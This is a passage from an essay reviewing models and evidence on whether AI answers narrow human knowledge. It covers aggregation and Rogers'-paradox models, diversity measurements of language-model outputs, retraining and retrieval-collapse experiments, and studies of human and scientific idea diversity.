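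Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI in the model cannot produce general knowledge, although AlphaFold's protein structures and comparable work in mathematics show that real AI does. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. In one extension of their model, AI adds a constant stream of general knowledge, so the stock cannot fall to zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. In another, better AI also improves pooling. With α = 1.2, general knowledge still falls towards zero as accuracy rises, even if the pool grows tenfold with each extra unit of precision, because people have so little left to pool.

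Neither extension covers the case where AI makes more discoveries as its advice improves. General knowledge could then grow as AI improves. This seems to me the most serious objection to the model, and it also applies to Peterson's.

### An AI that averages everyone's beliefs

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, cite Peterson when discussing concerns about collapse, which they call "often described informally". Each person in their model starts with one noisy observation of the truth and repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they listen to. An AI takes a weighted average of everyone's beliefs, blends it with its own previous output and feeds the result back. Everyone eventually agrees, and the question is how close their consensus comes to the plain average of the original observations, which is the best estimate available.

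People listen mostly to their own group, so a majority's views already count for too much. The AI's designers could offset this through the weights they give each group in training, but they don't know exactly how segregated the society is or how much each group relies on AI. If the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, it can still help in a particular society, but essentially no choice of weights improves on having no AI across the whole range of possible societies. Some choices do if the AI updates more slowly, because it then retains more of what people thought beforehand, whereas a fast AI mostly absorbs beliefs it has just influenced.

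Local AI systems, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of one topic, improve learning on every topic. Replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one topic. The setup somewhat favours local systems, since each is trained on exactly the right people and has most influence among them.

Nobody in this model can look for new information, so it doesn't directly test Peterson's hope, but it does suggest an obstacle. People notice that their knowledge is too narrow when they meet someone who disagrees, and in this model the disagreement disappears whether or not the consensus is right.

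### Rogers' paradox and the value of checking

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a population in which people can learn for themselves, which takes effort, or copy someone else without that effort. Copying works well while it is rare, because most of the people they could copy have learned for themselves. As it spreads, more people copy other copiers, whose information may be out of date. Copying stops spreading when it is no more beneficial than learning for oneself, and by then the population does no better on average than one that never copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

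Le applies it to people who can ask an AI model instead of finding out for themselves, when the next model trains on what they write. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, finding out costs $c$, and each fact changes with probability $u$ between models. If copying is otherwise perfect, the AI's accuracy $a$ and the share $f$ of its training text that comes from people who found out for themselves settle at

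$$a = 1-c, \qquad f = \frac{u(1-c)}{c(1-u)}$$

With a cost of 0.3 and 5% of facts changing, the AI is right 70% of the time, and 12% of the text has to be fresh. If AI writes 30% of the text directly, about 18% of people must keep finding things out. The average payoff is 0.7, the same as without AI. An AI that always states the majority view in its training text needs 32% fresh text instead of 12%, because a new fact has to appear more often than the old one before the AI repeats it.

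Le's experiments support the part about outdated facts. Le trained successive language models on text about 2,000 fictional people, some of whom moved to another city between generations. When 40% of the people moved each time and 30% of the text was fresh, models that inherited their predecessor's weights named a former city for 21% of people. Models trained only on fresh text did so for at most 3%. The experiments did not test how people choose between asking an AI and finding out for themselves.

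In this model people do correct the AI, as Peterson hopes, but only until learning something themselves has no higher payoff than asking the AI. The strict paradox also requires everyone to have the same cost of learning. When costs vary evenly between 0 and 0.6, and AI again writes 30% of the text, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.84, with the gains going to people whose learning costs are high.

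Checking answers helps more. If people can verify an answer at a cost of 0.05 and find out for themselves only when it is wrong, accuracy and the average payoff both settle at about 0.93, and the arrangement is stable. When finding out costs 0.3, checking raises the average payoff above its level in the paradox as long as it costs less than 0.21. This is a good argument for AI tools that make sources easy to consult.

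It helps less with the narrowing that Peterson describes, because checking catches answers that are false or out of date. In the earlier inflation example, someone who checked the answer would find it sound, and nothing in the answer would lead them to look for the missing schools of thought.

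## Evidence from AI outputs, retraining experiments and human use

Whether knowledge collapse could happen outside a simulation depends on how narrow AI answers are, whether they get narrower when models are trained on AI output, and whether people who use AI end up with a narrower range of ideas. The evidence is strongest on the first question and weakest on the last.

### How varied AI answers are

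In 2024, Peterson ran a small test on four models that are now long out of date: GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. Peterson asked them what human well-being depends on according to philosophers, a question with no agreed answer. The test used five versions of the prompt, with increasingly strong requests for variety. The last requested up to twenty names from a particular region, such as China or the Islamic world. Peterson then matched the philosophers and schools of thought in the answers to a reference list of 2,693.

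Aristotle came up 4,779 times, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum 1,080 times, and the medieval Persian philosopher Avicenna 57 times (83 with a variant of the name). Peterson concedes that Aristotle is a good answer to this question, but most of the prompts asked for diversity.

Peterson also scored the answers for evenness, which is 1 if every name on the list comes up equally often and near 0 if one name dominates. The plain question scored 0.55 on average, and naming a region raised this to 0.86. Asking only for "diverse philosophers" didn't help, and the average of the published scores fell to 0.46. So the models could produce much rarer names, but only after Peterson supplied a list of 34 regions, and a student who has never heard of Islamic philosophy wouldn't know to ask for it.

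The test did not compare the AI answers with human-written sources. Introductory textbooks may favour Aristotle just as heavily, so the results show that AI answers were uneven, but not that they were narrower than what people would otherwise read. The reference list also came partly from the models' own answers, so it could easily lack philosophers no model named.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) provide a baseline and a much larger test in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (earlier titled *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*). They measured epistemic diversity, the variety of distinct claims about the world in a body of text. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries, using 200 prompts for each topic. They then used language models to split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims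 and group those that meant the same thing.

Their measure, Hill-Shannon diversity, comes from ecology, where it describes the variety of species in a sample:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of claims that have meaning $i$. The score is the number of equally common meanings that would be just as varied. If four meanings each account for 25% of the claims, the score is 4. If one accounts for 85% and the others for 5% each, the score is only 1.8, because most of the claims have the same meaning. On this scale, the names in GPT-3.5's answers in Peterson's test scored 77 for the plain question, 19 when the prompt asked for diverse philosophers, and 788 when it named regions.

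Wright and colleagues found that diversity rose over about three years of model releases in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. But every system was still less diverse than the top 40 Google results for the same topic. The search results scored 3,110 on average, 18.7% higher than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the most diverse model. The real gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the samples of model output.

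Letting models look up web pages before answering raised their diversity score by about 657 points, or 70%, from a baseline of about 940. Small models scored 219 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models scored 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same claims. But small models tend to make more mistakes, and the measure counts a false claim as one more meaning, so some of their extra diversity may come from errors.

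Retrieval helped most with topics from countries such as the United States, for which the search results were more varied. Wright and colleagues also compared the models' English answers with Wikipedia on topics from eight other countries. The answers reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language version for five of the countries, and the local-language version significantly more for none.

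These findings are good evidence against the idea that AI answers are getting steadily narrower. They also give some reason to doubt that losses are already compounding between generations of AI, since newer models gave more varied answers even though they were presumably trained on a web with more AI text. However, Peterson's basic argument only requires AI to be cheaper and narrower than whatever it replaces, and the models were still narrower than a simple web search. Peterson also expects the greatest losses in obscure subjects, which Wright and colleagues excluded by choosing only topics with a reasonably good English Wikipedia page.

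*Narrowing the Horizon*, by Peter, Simperl and Devlin, examined which ideas disappear, something a diversity score doesn't show. The study asked models for solutions to climate change before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher for large post-trained models than for smaller raw ones. Post-trained models rarely mentioned alternative economic systems or social and political change. A specialised climate model preserved more of the original variety, and telling models to brainstorm first restored a little of it.

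This suggests that much of the narrowing comes from how developers train models to please users, which Peterson worried about, and not from a lack of knowledge. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because typical prompts asked for one sentence on the best or most promising solution. A model that gives its best answer should give much the same one every time.

AlphaFold and similar systems have already produced results beyond the centre of existing knowledge, so a fixed truncation limit does not accurately describe AI in general. But these discoveries are weak evidence about everyday chatbot use, where nearly everyone who asks about inflation, for example, may still get much the same answer.

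### What happens when AI learns from AI

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of different models degrades less than a single model when trained on AI text. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote new text. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled this text, split it equally among the copies as training data for the next round, and repeated the process for ten rounds. They judged the models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real human text.

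A single model did best only over the first two or three rounds, and then its performance fell sharply. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best. Sixteen models started badly because each had so little text to learn from, but they improved over time. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds, and with a larger version of one model it reached 16 within ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the AI text with human text improved performance, especially when there was only one model, but it hardly changed the best number of models.

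In Peterson's simulation, all AI samples come from the same central region, so a second AI system would add nothing. Hodel and West's results suggest that systems with different gaps could compensate for one another, but they note that today's large models produce broadly similar text. Their experiment measured how well models predict text, not how varied their output is, and it used models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. Hodel and West also acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from giving each model less bad data to train on.

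Most of these runs replaced all the training text with AI output after the first round. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this the main unrealistic assumption, because new text on the internet accumulates alongside the old. They point to proofs that a model's average prediction error grows without limit if each round's data replace the last, but stays bounded if the data accumulate, even when the human share shrinks towards zero. In one simple mathematical model, total collapse takes so long with realistic amounts of data that developers could train trillions of models before noticing it.

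That is a strong case against the most alarming predictions, but it is less reassuring about rare knowledge, because a model can predict text well on average while getting worse on unusual material. Schaeffer and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how accumulating data affects the other kinds of collapse, or how much of the tails models will lose and how quickly.

Answers can also narrow without any retraining. In *RAG Collapse*, Gregory Druck and Ethan Smith of the firm Graphite studied what happens when a model looks up articles based on its own earlier answers. They gave a model real web pages as sources and had it answer the same question ten times. Then they had it expand one or more of its answers into articles, added these to the sources and asked again. They counted a list question, such as one about the best video games, as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items,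 and an open-ended question as collapsed when the answers in every pair they sampled were paraphrases of each other.

Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. The main comparison used GPT-5.2 Chat:

| What happened to the sources in each round | List questions collapsed at the end | Open-ended questions collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own articles replaced all of them | 88% | 91% |
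| One of its articles replaced one of them | 88% | 95% |
| One of its articles joined a searchable pool | 77% | 75% |

At the start, the answers to 2–3% of the list questions had already collapsed, compared with 21–32% for the open-ended questions, so the list questions are the better evidence. A single article had a surprisingly large effect. After Druck and Smith swapped one source, the answers to 23% of the list questions had collapsed, compared with 29% after they swapped every source. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4% of the time. It still favoured its own articles among sources that scored equally well for directness, organisation and relevance. The answers did not collapse when Druck and Smith added none of the model's own articles.

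The searchable pool is the most worrying case because it kept every original page. Accumulating data may protect a model in training, but it doesn't guarantee varied answers if the model reads only the top results and favors its own output. This also complicates the advice to rely on retrieval, which greatly increased diversity in Wright and colleagues' tests. They warn that AI text in the sources could erase that benefit.

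These experiments match Peterson's layers of AI systems more closely than retraining does, though the losses are partly random and don't come only from the tails. Items that few of the first answers mentioned usually dropped out, but so did 7–10% of the items that all of them had mentioned. No new human articles entered the sources, and every added article answered the exact question being asked, which probably made collapse more likely than it is on the real web. Druck and Smith estimate that 43% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 were AI-generated, up from 39% in January, but they can't tell how many of those pages came from ChatGPT's own answers, and they don't show that collapse is already happening.

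### Whether people's ideas become less varied

Wikipedia is a partial record of what a society knows. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, fitted a model of its growth to the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after. In the model, the number of new pages depends on human contributions and on demand for AI answers. The coefficient for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22, while the coefficient for AI demand rose from practically zero to 0.96. They say this is consistent with AI partly replacing human contributions.

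I would not put much weight on this evidence, because the study observed no AI-written text. It used Wikipedia's page views to represent demand for AI and the number of active editors to represent human skill. The fit shows only that page creation came to track page views more closely and editor numbers less closely, which could have many causes. It also doesn't measure the variety of topics, since a thousand new pages about footballers would count the same as a thousand about forgotten crafts.

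*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment on how AI affects the variety of metaphors people write. Writers who received ideas from AI produced the least varied collection, but those who came up with their own ideas and used AI to polish the wording preserved their variety. If this holds for knowledge more generally, whether people first do some exploring of their own matters more than whether they use AI.

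Mixed groups may also do better than AI alone. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) describes a 2025 creative-writing experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which AI agents started ahead of people but became less varied over time. Groups of humans and AI started lower, gradually improved, and ended with a balance of quality and variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas were less varied than human ideas in all five datasets it combined. However, the AI ideas came from GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the datasets don't show what people would do with them. Creative tasks like these can't show whether people would return to harder sources once they found rare knowledge valuable, as Peterson's self-correction requires.

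Scientists have good reasons to look for rare knowledge, and they leave a detailed record. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched 41.3 million natural science papers for those that used AI methods. They used a language model to map the papers by topic, with similar papers close together, and compared how much of the map random batches of AI and non-AI papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less and were associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. Yet scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations.

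This closely resembles the externality in Peterson's model. But most of the AI in these papers was conventional machine learning, not chatbots, and the narrowing seems to come from researchers moving to topics with plenty of data. AI papers also made up only 0.75% of the total, so their clustering doesn't show that science as a whole became narrower.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that AI was associated with broader reading. They studied 246 million visits to documents on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, before and after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, visitors from Bing began opening books 26.3% more often, and they also began opening slightly newer and less-cited work. Scientists whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing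 also became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the work they cited was on average about four and a half months newer.

The two studies can both be right. AI that helps with searching may lead scientists to a wider range of literature, while AI used as a research method draws them towards questions with large datasets. Kusumegi and colleagues caution that they can't establish cause and effect, partly because scientists choose whether to use AI. Their averages also don't measure how much scientists' reading overlaps, so everyone could cite more books and newer papers while converging on the same ones.

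The most recent study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines and found little change of any kind. Some words became more or less common, but most trends from before 2023 continued. Topics in biomedical papers appeared to become less diverse, but this was largely because article formats had become more standardised. This is a reason for caution about other text-based measures of variety, because writing can become more uniform without its ideas becoming less varied.

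Three years may be too short to detect losses that are supposed to build up over generations, and the self-correction Peterson describes is especially likely among scientists. A student or office worker who reads a summary to save time has much less reason to go back to the original, and none of these studies tracks how such people's knowledge changes over time.
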